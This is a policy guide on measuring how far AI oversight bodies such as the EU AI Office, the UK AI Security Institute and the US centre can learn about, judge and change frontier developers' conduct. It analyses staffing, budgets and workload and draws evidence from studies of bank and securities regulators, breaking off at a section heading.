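# How to measure the effective reach of AI oversight bodies over frontier developers

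## Define the body, the developers and what counts as reach

AI oversight bodies are public bodies that test, supervise or regulate the companies building artificial intelligence. The best-known ones date from 2023 and 2024. Governments and commentators usually describe them by what is easy to count, such as staff, budgets, agencies and laws. Those figures show an organisation's size, but not whether its staff can find out what a developer is doing, judge whether it is dangerous, and get the developer to change it.

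Two hypothetical bodies illustrate the difference. A testing institute employs 200 people, many of them good machine-learning engineers, who examine whichever models companies choose to hand over. A regulator employs fifteen people and has the legal power to demand documents and answers from any developer and to fine those that refuse. The institute is far ahead on headcount, but if a company keeps its most capable model for internal use and offers the institute an older one, the institute's staff will learn nothing about the more capable model. The regulator could oblige the company to disclose that model with one letter, though its fifteen employees may not understand the answers they get.

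### Three bodies and the companies they deal with

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, months before the EU's AI Act came into force. The office is part of the Commission and supervises the developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which have many different uses. It is the only authority with that task across the EU and can request model evaluations and impose fines, according to *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its staff also write guidance, commission research and represent the Commission in international AI forums, so not all of them supervise developers.

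The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute tests frontier models, often before release, and researches risks and safeguards. No statute lets it compel a company to cooperate.

The US centre has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focus more on the potential of commercial AI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In 2026 it became CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence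 (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. It works through voluntary agreements.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. An assessor has to identify these companies from evidence about their models, then compare the list with the body's agreements or powers. If the list comes from the body's own agreements, the body will always appear to cover every developer. The US centre, for example, has agreements with five companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the addition of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 continued in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A list of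 these signatories could miss frontier developers, since it leaves out Meta and every Chinese company.

### Paper and practice

An oversight body's formal presence is what exists on paper (the body itself, its mandate, its posts and its budget). Its effective reach is how far it can learn about, judge and change what developers do. Although these terms are new, they name an old distinction that two older literatures help to draw.

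The American legal scholar Roscoe Pound gave the distinction between written law and law in practice its best-known name in a 1910 essay, *Law in Books and Law in Action*. Decoux translates and introduces the essay in *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*. Pound began with Tom Sawyer and Huck Finn digging a tunnel to free a prisoner. Tom has read that prisoners always dig with knives, so the boys use knives until about midnight and make little progress. Tom then throws his knife away and asks Huck for a knife. Huck eventually hands him a pickaxe, and Tom goes back to work without a word. Pound thought lawyers had always done much the same, keeping the old rule while quietly doing something else in practice. He blamed a legal profession closed to the social sciences, rigid legislation, and slow, complicated and expensive administrative machinery.

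Pound was writing mainly about courts that bent outdated rules, so his essay applies only loosely to AI oversight. (Decoux notes that people cite it more for its title than for its content.) Still, Tom's practice in the story worked better than his rule, and an oversight body's practice can likewise exceed its powers on paper or fall short of them. A body without legal powers may get deep access because companies value its tests, while a body with strong powers may not use them. An assessor who looks only for shortfalls will underrate the voluntary body.

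*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) described a more worrying gap, in the governments of poor countries. It used a term from the sociology of organisations, isomorphic mimicry, for an institution that copies the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere and gains legitimacy from the resemblance without doing the job. In the Solomon Islands, an international assistance mission spent millions of dollars on a modern courthouse and jail. The courts used the new building twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Mozambique reformed its public finance laws and averaged a B on indicators of its written rules, but a C on indicators of what officials did.

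Their example from India is closest to the problem of counting an oversight body's staff. In 1996 researchers surveyed rural schools in several states and found 48 per cent of teachers absent. A national programme launched in 2001 raised school budgets, improved buildings, and hired and trained teachers. Enrolment rose, and many people called the programme a success. But when the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for teacher absence was still 48 per cent.

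Pritchett and colleagues chose these cases because they knew them well, and the cases do not show that any AI oversight body is a mimic. But the mechanism also applies to AI oversight. An organisation can earn its standing through results or by resembling an admired model, and resemblance is easier when results are hard to see. They are hard to see in AI oversight because an accident that testing prevented leaves no trace. The same scholars also offer a more charitable explanation for weak performance, which they call premature load bearing, where governments and donors give a young organisation tasks it cannot yet handle. A body that imitates and one that is merely new can look identical in a single year's figures, so telling them apart requires a series of observations over time.

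### Four ways to measure a government body

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services. He compared four ways of measuring it and found fault with all of them.

One can examine procedures, in the tradition of the sociologist Max Weber, by asking whether officials get their posts on merit, whether their duties have clear limits, and what technical qualifications they need. Fukuyama would keep some of these questions, but he objects that good procedures may not bring good results. Weber's list omits the power to enforce, and a bureaucracy that recruits strictly on merit can still be very poor at getting things done.

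Capacity measures cover a government's money and professional staff. The usual proxy is tax revenue as a share of the economy. Fukuyama separated actual from potential capacity. The United States collected far more tax during the two world wars than in peacetime, so a low peacetime figure partly reflects a choice. Governments also waste money, and some govern well on very little; he cited Judith Tendler's study of one such state in north-east Brazil. Averages can hide strong agencies inside weak governments, so in AI oversight, figures for a parent department are a poor guide to the testing team inside it.

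He rejected output measures, meaning results such as literacy or health, for three reasons. First, results depend on much besides the government. The Coleman Report of the 1960s found that American pupils' families and friends mattered far more to their education than what the public sector put into schools. Second, measurement distorts. Teachers teach to the test, and the speed of a court doesn't show the quality of its justice. Third, a government can get results by unacceptable means, as when police reduce crime through mass arrests and torture. The first two objections apply to AI with little change. A year without an AI disaster may be due to careful developers or to luck. If a ministry rewards the number of evaluations, testers have a reason to run many shallow ones.

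Autonomy is the discretion that politicians leave an agency, and it grows as their instructions become fewer and more general. Fukuyama expected agencies to perform worst at both extremes. An agency under detailed orders cannot use its judgement, and one without political control begins to set its own goals, as the armed forces of imperial Germany and Japan did when they took over foreign policy. The best level of autonomy rises with an agency's capacity, since one would trust skilled professionals with more discretion than incompetent appointees. He objects that experts surveyed about autonomy lack a clear idea of what they are rating, and that a count of political appointees captures only interference through personnel.

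Fukuyama settled on capacity and autonomy together, and warned that a single aggregate score can mislead. He offered this as a framework for discussion, and doubted that the data for it existed for any country. It is a good starting point for AI oversight, but it leaves out access. An education ministry can send an inspector into a school, whereas the staff of an AI oversight body may be skilled and free from interference and still have no right to see the model they are supposed to judge.

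### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Discussions of oversight often confuse inputs, outputs and outcomes. Pre-deployment evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model before its release, shows the difference. The inputs might be ten testers and the computing they need, which a government pays for. The output is the testers' report that a certain way of phrasing requests gets a new model to help with a cyberattack. The outcomes are that the developer fixes this weakness before release and fewer attackers succeed.

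Most of Fukuyama's "output measures" count as outcomes in this usage. The outcome in the example has two parts. A second test can show whether the developer closed the gap, but it is much harder to tell whether fewer attacks succeeded, because attackers have other tools and the developer may have been about to fix the fault anyway.

### The five links of effective reach

Effective reach is how far an oversight body can learn about, judge and change the risk-relevant conduct of frontier developers. It has five parts, or links.

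| Link | What the assessor asks | An example of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Legal coverage | Which developers, and which stages of their work, do the body's powers or agreements apply to? | The agreement covers models on release, while the riskiest model runs only inside the company. |
| Access and technical ability | What can staff inspect, when and on whose terms, and can they make sense of it? | Testers get a few days with a finished model and see nothing of the company's own safety tests. |
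| Detection | How soon does the body learn of an incident or a dangerous change? | Staff read about the incident in the newspaper. |
| Independence | Can the body act against the wishes of industry, or of its own government? | A minister holds back an awkward finding. |
| Follow-through | After a finding, does anyone demand a remedy, carry it out and check it? | The company thanks the testers and releases the model unchanged. |

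The links depend on each other, so their marks cannot simply be added up. A body with full marks on four links and none on the fifth would score 80 per cent but may have no effect. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) gives an example, arguing that a body with independence but no guaranteed access can evaluate only what it is allowed to see. According to the essay, companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. The essay is about how to design a future US regulator and does not draw on a systematic survey. But Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, so both have inside knowledge of US government work on AI.

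A power to demand documents is also of little use to officials who never hear that something has happened, because they do not know what to ask for or when. Even excellent access achieves little if a minister can suppress what the testers find. Unlike the other links, independence has no fixed place in the sequence, because pressure can determine both which models get tested and what happens to the report.

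A body may still have reach when one link is broken, because something else can take that link's place. An employee of the developer may disclose what formal access would never have revealed. A body that cannot order a fix can sometimes publish its findings so that customers, journalists or another agency put pressure on the developer. Some developers will fix a fault voluntarily. An assessor can count such a substitute if they name it and show at least one occasion when it worked.

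This is a working definition. There is no agreed measure of the reach of AI oversight, and the public indices of AI governance mostly count laws, strategies and institutions. Another assessor could reasonably divide the links differently, for example by separating access from the ability to use it. The tests that oversight bodies use to judge models are also unsettled. Nguyen and colleagues pointed to benchmarks that stop being useful as models reach the top scores, results reported without their uncertainty, and certificates that go out of date when the system changes.

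Fukuyama's case against output measures also applies to the last link, follow-through, because developers act for many reasons. The best defence is for the assessor to make a narrow claim, tracing a particular finding to a particular change at a particular company and checking whether the company had already planned that change. This can show that the body affected the company, but not that the world is safer.

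### What to settle before collecting evidence

Two careful people can disagree about an oversight body's reach because they are answering different questions. Writing down five choices at the start helps avoid this.

The assessor first has to define the body, whose boundaries can be hard to draw. CAISI is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and an assessor who counts a parent organisation's staff or legal powers as the centre's own will overrate it. The assessor also has to decide in advance who gets credit for a result. If testers at the UK institute find a flaw and a minister then phones the company, the result could be credited to the institute or to the government.

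The next step is to name the developers, based on evidence about their models, and then the risks. The US agreements of May 2026 concern national security testing. Good reach over cyberattacks or biological weapons is not evidence of reach over privacy or the effects of chatbots on children, and a single verdict across all risks would hide any difference between them.

The date matters more here than with older regulators. The American centre announced agreements with two developers in 2024. By May 2026 it had agreements with five, and the terms had changed, so an undated judgement about it could be right for one year and wrong for the next. Each piece of evidence also needs a date, because a description of access under an old agreement may not hold under its replacement.

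The remaining choice is whether to measure what the body could do (capacity) or what it has done (performance). This follows Fukuyama's distinction between potential and actual capacity. A regulator that has never fined anyone may have had no cause, no will or no usable power, and its record alone isn't enough to tell which. A young body may have so little record that only its capacity can be assessed, and assessing untested capacity is partly guesswork. The practical answer is to give each link two entries, one for capacity and one for performance. If the body has had no occasion to act, the performance entry stays blank, because a zero would wrongly suggest a failure.

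## Break down staff and budget figures

An assessor of capacity will find staff and budget figures first, because governments publish them and journalists repeat them. Press reports in 2026 put the EU AI Office's staff at about 35, 40, 125, 145 or 165 people. Most of these numbers are right for some part of the office or for some date, so the assessor first needs to find out which staff and what date each one covers.

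### The EU AI Office in 2026

Four sources give staff counts for the whole AI Office. The European Commission published one on its web page in May. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports another, which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave in answer to a question from a member of the European Parliament. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) includes a breakdown by team from a Commission official. The latest total appeared in October in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, a story from the news agency AFP published in The New Indian Express.

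Three further counts cover only the AI safety unit (A3), which supervises the most capable models. The first is from Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The second is from the Croatian news site tportal, which drew on Politico. The third is from the New York Times, cited in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Staff | What the number covers |
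|---|---|---|---|
| May | European Commission | more than 125 | Whole office, including technology specialists, lawyers and administrative assistants |
| June | Pisonero Hernández | more than 140 | Whole office |
| June | Pisonero Hernández | more than 40 | AI safety unit |
| 28 July | Stan | 36 | AI safety unit |
| 30 July | Soares | 145 | Whole office, in six teams |
| 30 July | Soares | 38 | AI safety unit |
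| 30 July | Soares | 34 | Regulation and compliance unit |
| August | tportal | 37 | AI safety unit |
| 27 September | Uuk | about 40 | AI safety unit |
| October | The New Indian Express | around 125 | Whole office |

For the whole office, 145 is the best figure because it is the most precise, comes with a breakdown, and fits Virkkunen's reply. The AFP count was published more recently but appears to be out of date, since it matches the Commission's web page and the figure that Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025. AFP may well have taken it from an outdated page. If the count were current, the office would have lost about twenty people just after it gained its enforcement powers, and no other source mentions that.

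Counts of the AI safety unit's staff range from 36 to a little over 40. Rounding and a few arrivals and departures could explain the difference.

Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, told Soares that only about 35 people "work on enforcement". She could mean the AI safety unit, which has 38 people, or the regulation and compliance unit, which has 34. Both units help to enforce the AI Act, and together they make up half of the office's staff, with 72 people. The Swedish business site Dagens PS took a similar estimate to mean the people who supervise the most powerful models.

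The other 73 people either manage the office or work in its four remaining units. According to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, one unit deals with health and the life sciences, one with robotics and excellence in AI, one with socially useful applications, and one with innovation and policy coordination. Little of their work is likely to involve checking what OpenAI or DeepSeek is doing. Even the 72 have other duties, since the office also enforces bans on manipulative systems and rules on labelling AI-generated content for some of the products that use general-purpose models.

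So three staff counts are defensible for July 2026: 145 for the office, 72 for enforcement in the broad sense, and 38 for frontier supervision. Anyone assessing reach over frontier developers should start from the 38 and add people from other units only if there is evidence that they do the same work.

### Posts announced and posts filled

In July, 38 was both the size of the AI safety unit and, separately, the number of extra employees the Commission had proposed for the office's new enforcement tasks. Soares reported that the extra posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. A day later, the Associated Press wrote that the EU was expanding the office with 38 more people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. A reader who added these 38 to the 145 would have counted posts that had no approved funding yet.

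Earlier hiring plans are a reason for caution. In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That November MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 more, to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting where companies can try out AI systems). By the end of July 2026 the office had 145 staff, so it had grown by at most 20 in about ten months, although it had planned to grow by 35 in three or four. The plans for 35, 53 and 38 posts may also overlap, so adding them could count the same post twice.

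The highest total, 165, adds 40 new hires to the outdated figure of 125. *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown* (Nair, 2026) reported a recruitment drive in September, and a related article on the same site, Forkast, gave about 165 as the resulting total. Adding the 40 to 145 instead would give 185, but only if the office filled every post and nobody left. The site labels Nair a "Forkast mind", apparently an AI program, so an assessor should check the recruitment itself against the Commission's vacancy notices.

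A simple remedy is to keep separate columns for posts proposed, posts in an adopted budget, posts advertised and posts filled, each with a date. Only the filled posts show how many people are working now, but the other columns help with forecasts. Comparing all four over several years shows how far an organisation's hiring falls behind its plans.

### Engineers, lawyers and outside experts

Supervision needs both technical and legal staff, and the assessor should count them separately because a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of the other. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request for information under the AI Act has to state its legal basis and purpose, identify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. A lawyer can draft everything except the most important part, the information required.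 An engineer who knows how companies train and test models can identify that information, but may write a request that a company's lawyers can resist.

The type of technical skill matters too. Virkkunen said that most of the AI safety unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". This is reassuring about cyberattacks, but it doesn't show how many of the unit's staff could judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

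The UK institute employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. Its total headcount was 1.7 times that of the EU office a year later. But if between 21 and 38 people in the EU's AI safety unit are technical, the institute had about two to four times as many technical staff, though technical staff elsewhere in the EU office would narrow that gap. The institute also has no law to enforce, which leaves its staff more time for testing and research.

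Outside experts are easy to overcount. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts who support enforcement. Adding them to the AI safety unit's 38 staff would overstate its capacity, because panel members have other jobs and advise national authorities as well as the AI Office. If each member worked ten days a year, which is purely an assumption, the panel would contribute 600 days, or 120 weeks, equivalent to fewer than three full-time employees working 44 weeks each. The assessor can convert contractors and seconded staff (people on loan from another employer) in the same way, using the days in their contracts. Recording who else pays them is also useful, since a contractor may work for the developers too.

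### Budgets in Britain and the United States

Two published comparisons of the British and American bodies seem to conflict. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the UK institute's funding at almost six times that of the American centre, then still called CAISI. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put the British budget at about eight times the American one.

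The gap comes from the American budget figures. Associated Press used the centre's regular allocation of $10 million a year. Transformer used $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. The two comparisons imply similar UK budgets of $80 million a year (eight times $10 million) and $90 million a year (six times $15 million). The $15 million figure is better for assessing a single year's work, while the $10 million figure is better for planning beyond the loan.

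American budget proposals need the same care as European job announcements. Congress usually authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another, and an agency can spend only what it has received. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for the centre, but nobody had introduced it by July. A second bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed.

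Start-up funding should also be listed separately from annual budgets. The UK institute began with £100 million (about $135 million) and the EU AI Office with €46.5 million (about $55 million), according to Center for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. Treating the £100 million as a yearly budget would overstate the institute's current funding by at least half. The EU figure covers an office where most staff do not supervise frontier developers.

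The best available evidence on the American centre's staff is Transformer's report that the UK institute had more than three times as many people. If the institute still had about 250, the centre had at most about 83. The centre's funding suggests a lower number. Assuming an employee costs $200,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 50 people and leaves nothing for computing.

A budget assessment should list computing separately. Testers must run a model many thousands of times, and tests in which it works through a long task on its own use far more computing than a list of questions. A team that can't afford this will run fewer or shorter trials and may miss rare behaviour. None of the budget figures above separates computing from salaries. The assessor should ask the body for that split, and also whether developers provide free use of their models, because a company that pays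 for the testing can limit how much is done.

### Pay, vacancies and turnover

The EU office struggles to hire partly because of pay. In 2025 it advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales left little room to compete. The UK institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates.

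Higher salaries alone would not solve the problem. The Commission must hire EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance nationalities, while the UK institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Recruitment in Brussels takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told tportal that the Commission also needed to offer secure contracts and direct channels of communication.

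Some vacancies do more damage than others. The AI safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole AI Office, also managed the unit. The Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse in January 2026. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy, but had not worked on AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. By August 2026 it had gone to Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. Each of these gaps appears in a headcount as one missing person out of more than a hundred. Similarly, CAISSI's budget doesn't show that it had no permanent director in November 2026.

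An assessor can calculate turnover by dividing the number of people who left over twelve months by the average number in post. Press reports cover only individual cases. At least two members of the EU office moved to the UK institute in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz moved in the opposite direction. Wout Schellaert, who had earlier tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined the Commission at the start of 2025 and had left by August 2026. These cases are too few to calculate a rate, but they show why the assessor should ask for separate figures on departures among technical specialists. Losing four specialists could set back a unit of 38 more than losing ten people from the rest of the office.

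### From headcount to weeks of work

A headcount becomes more informative when the assessor divides it by the work to be done. The following calculation is illustrative. It starts with the lowest count of the EU's AI safety unit, 36 people, and assumes that each works 44 weeks a year after holidays and illness. It also assumes that they spend 60 per cent of that time supervising developers and the rest on guidance, training and internal business:

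36 staff × 44 weeks × 0.6 = about 950 staff-weeks a year

If 12 developers each make four major releases a year, each of the 48 releases gets about 20 staff-weeks. That is five people working for four weeks, in which they must read the developer's safety documents, ask questions, run tests, write up the results and check any remedy.

An assessor can use press coverage to estimate the number of developers. Soares and tportal together name ten large developers that the EU rules cover: Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and xAI. This list is not a legal register, and some of the ten may not be at the frontier. The number of releases is still an assumption, but an assessor can replace it by counting each company's major model announcements over the previous twelve months, with a written rule for what counts as major.

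| Staff | Developers | Major releases each | Staff-weeks per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| 40 | 12 | 4 | 22 |
| 36 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| 36 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 76 | 12 | 4 | 42 |
| 160 | 12 | 4 | 88 |
| 160 | 12 | 8 | 44 |

Settling whether the staff count is 36 or 40 takes some effort and changes the result by two weeks. Doubling the pace of releases halves the result. The row with 76 staff shows the result if all 38 proposed posts went to the AI safety unit, which nobody has promised.

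Larger counts of companies would be wrong to use here because they include developers of ordinary general-purpose models, who create work for the AI Office but are mostly not the frontier unit's concern. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In August 2026, the AI Office sent requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries nor joined informal talks with it.

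The American centre's testing agreements cover only the five companies that Axios listed. At four releases each, that is 20 releases a year. If the centre had 40 staff and they also spent 60 per cent of their time on this work, each release would get about 53 staff-weeks, well over twice the European figure. The actual figure could be much lower, because the centre also tests foreign models and is supposed to coordinate other federal agencies on AI risks. Still, a small body that deals with few companies can have more time for each model than a larger body that deals with many.

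Averages also don't show when several reviews are due at once. On these assumptions, the EU unit has about 22 staff-weeks of supervision available each week, roughly enough for one release. If three companies release models in the same week, their reviews must be shallower or later. A serious incident that occupied six people for ten weeks would also use up the time for three releases.

### The proposal for 160 staff

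Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks later asked for 160 in an open letter. The letter adds political support for the target but doesn't provide a second estimate of the staff needed.

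The recommended 160 people would all supervise general-purpose models, so the office's total staff of 145 is not the right comparison. The nearest current figure is the 38 people in the AI safety unit, or at most the 72 in both enforcement units. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, went further in December 2024, arguing that those two units alone needed at least 200.

Christoph does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160, or whether it compared the office with other regulators. The assessor should look for both in the think tank's report before relying on the number. If it comes from a list of tasks, the assessor can check the time allowed for each. If it comes from the size of another regulator, the assessor should check whether that regulator oversees a similar number of companies and products.

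The workload calculation gives a rough independent check. With 48 releases a year, 160 people would have about 88 staff-weeks for each. That could be more than necessary if successive models are similar enough for testers to reuse most of their work, or if the EU can rely on results from the UK institute. It could be too little if releases become more frequent. If the number of releases rises by a factor of 4.4 by 2030, 160 people would have no more time for each than 36 have now. Under the EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the office also supervises AI products built by the maker of the underlying model, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. If the same people do that work, the 60 per cent in the calculation is too high.

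### Why ratios to developers' staff mislead

Total headcount is a poor guide to whether a regulator can supervise a developer, although critics of AI oversight sometimes contrast the regulator's few dozen people with the developer's thousands. Most of Google's or Amazon's employees have nothing to do with frontier models. If a developer hires a thousand salespeople, the staff ratio gets worse, but the supervisor's task doesn't change.

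Checking is also different work from building, since a supervisor doesn't need to train its own model to find that a company skipped a promised test. But some checks need people as skilled as the developer's best, and a public body can have a favourable ratio and still lack them. A better comparison is with the developer's own team for the same risk, such as the people who test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. If a company has thirty people on that question and the public body has one, the body will probably have to rely on what the company tells it.

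### Staff-weeks as a ceiling

A body's staff and budget limit how much work it can do, so an assessor can use these figures to test claims about that work. Suppose an in-depth examination of one release takes 40 staff-weeks, and officials say the EU unit has examined all 48 releases in depth. The unit would have needed 1,920 staff-weeks, but it had about 950. Either the examinations were shallower than officials said, or someone else did part of the work, and the assessor can ask which. Contractors, shared results from other institutes and better testing software all let the same staff cover more, and the assessor can include any of these in the calculation once there is evidence of how much time it saves.

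The figures can't show how close a body comes to the ceiling. People may spend their weeks on the wrong models, or wait for access that a company is slow to grant. The figures also don't show whether doubling the staff would double what the body finds out. Answering that requires the longer records of regulators in fields such as banking and aviation. The assessor should therefore record a dated range of staff-weeks and its assumptions in the capacity entry, for example 920 to 1,060 a year for 35 to 40 people in the EU unit in mid-2026. The performance entry needs evidence of what those people did with the time.

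## Check what resources have predicted at other regulators

Economists have used some of the many staffing changes at older regulators to measure how much a regulator's resources affect the firms it supervises. Most of this evidence concerns banks, securities markets and polluting factories. It gives good reasons to count staff and money, although in one large experiment doubling the number of inspections made little difference.

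### Securities regulators' budgets and powers

In the 2000s several economists compared countries' securities laws with the size and activity of their stock markets. Markets tended to be larger where the law made companies disclose more and made it easier for investors to sue. The economists found no such link with public enforcement by regulators, and concluded that governments should put their effort into private enforcement instead.

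Earlier studies measured public enforcement by scoring the regulator's powers on paper. In *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, Jackson and Roe (2009) instead used the regulator's staff relative to the country's population and its budget relative to the economy. By these measures, countries with better-resourced regulators tended to have more developed markets. The earlier result on investors' lawsuits no longer held, though the result on disclosure did. Resources were therefore a better guide to market development than formal powers, but the legal duty to disclose still mattered.

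These are correlations between countries, and the causation could run the other way, since a large stock market can pay for a large regulator. Market size is also a loose measure of a regulator's effectiveness. A bigger market may mean that investors trust the regulator, but it doesn't measure how many frauds the regulator prevented.

Studying one regulator over time avoids comparisons between countries. *Public enforcement of securities market rules* (Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann, 2014) follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission from shortly after the Second World War to 2010. When the commission's resources rose, it became more active and companies complied better. This evidence bears more directly on companies' conduct, but the extra resources may not have caused the improvement. Congress may give a regulator more money after a scandal, when companies are already becoming more careful.

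### A supervisory office that lost its staff

The clearest evidence of cause and effect comes from an office move. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018), an early version of an article published in 2021, uses the move to study American savings and loan associations, or thrifts. Thrifts took deposits and lent mostly for house purchases, and regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In September 1983, the bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, a few months after getting approval. It offered employees poor relocation terms, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned.

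Almost all of the remaining eleven were clerical staff or junior assistants. Only two worked in the field, and they split almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum. The division had lost most of its ability to supervise, although a headcount would have shown that it kept nearly a quarter of its staff.

Regulators normally pay most attention to the riskiest firms, so a simple comparison can make supervision look harmful. The move avoided this problem because it had nothing to do with the condition of the thrifts. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and the official reason for choosing Dallas was better transport. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore compare federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. All of them faced the same federal rules, and only the supervision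 had changed.

The thrifts that lost their supervisors took more risk. Higher-risk property investments, as a share of assets, rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than at other thrifts on average, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. Their assets also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster. Their reported capital (the cushion that absorbs losses before depositors or insurers have to pay) improved slightly, but only because of accounting devices. Without those, it fell by about 1 per cent of assets. An official who relied on the thrifts' own reports would have thought they were getting safer.

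Kandrac and Schlusche attributed about 24 extra failures to the loss of supervision, at a cost to the public insurer of $5.4 billion. They called the calculation naive, so these figures are rough estimates. The finding that thrifts took more risk after losing supervision is firmer. Thrifts in Arkansas, which had little oil, took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which suggests that oil prices don't explain the increase. Similar commercial banks in the district had a different supervisor and showed no such change.

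The recovery began in early 1986, when other districts lent 250 people for six weeks of examinations. Examinations that year more than tripled from 1985, enforcement actions rose by 76 per cent, and the thrifts stopped adding extra risk. The visitors had an effect even though they knew almost nothing about the local thrifts beforehand.

The supervisors who resigned also had more authority than the examiners, a separate group of federal employees that lost fewer people. Examiners checked thrifts' books against the rules but could not judge what a loan was really worth or ask for corrections. Supervisors could do both, and could also contact a thrift's directors. Examinations also became rarer and shorter after the move, so the study can't separate the loss of authority from the loss of information. Still, it shows why an assessor should ask which employees can act on a finding.

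The main limitation is that the case was extreme. Supervision almost stopped for two years, just after Congress had let thrifts make riskier investments. This is strong evidence that a regulator needs some capable staff, but it doesn't show how much a regulator with 40 people would gain from hiring another 20. Kandrac and Schlusche contrasted their result with earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues, who found no relationship between the number of bank examiners and how lenient the regulator was.

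### Extra attention for some banks

A study of large American banks comes closer to measuring the effect of a modest increase in resources. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016), a working paper later published in a journal in 2020, uses the Federal Reserve's records of how its supervisors spend their time. The Federal Reserve divides its work among twelve districts and gives extra attention to the largest banks in each. A bank that would not stand out for its size in New York can be one of the largest in a district of small banks. The researchers could therefore match banks of similar size and business that received different amounts of supervision.

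A district's five largest banks got 15 to 50 per cent more supervisory hours than similar-sized banks outside the top five, according to the researchers' summary on Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog. Their share of troubled loans was about 15 to 25 per cent lower, and the difference in risk widened during downturns. Hirtle and colleagues estimated that 20 per cent more hours were associated with 9 to 10 per cent lower earnings volatility. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

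Being a district's leading bank may matter for other reasons. Such a bank could face less competition, for example, and so feel less pressure to take risks. The researchers tried to match banks on this but could not rule it out, and they had no measure of how good the supervision was. They also could not tell which activities made the difference, such as the extra examinations or conversations that strengthened the position of the bank's own risk managers.

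Five Federal Reserve employees wrote the two banking studies, and the Federal Reserve has an obvious interest in showing that supervision works. The results still deserve weight because the comparisons are careful and the two studies reach similar conclusions by different methods. Together, they suggest that an AI oversight body with very few skilled staff has little chance of influencing developers through its own work, and that extra supervisory time can help even where some supervision already exists.

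### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

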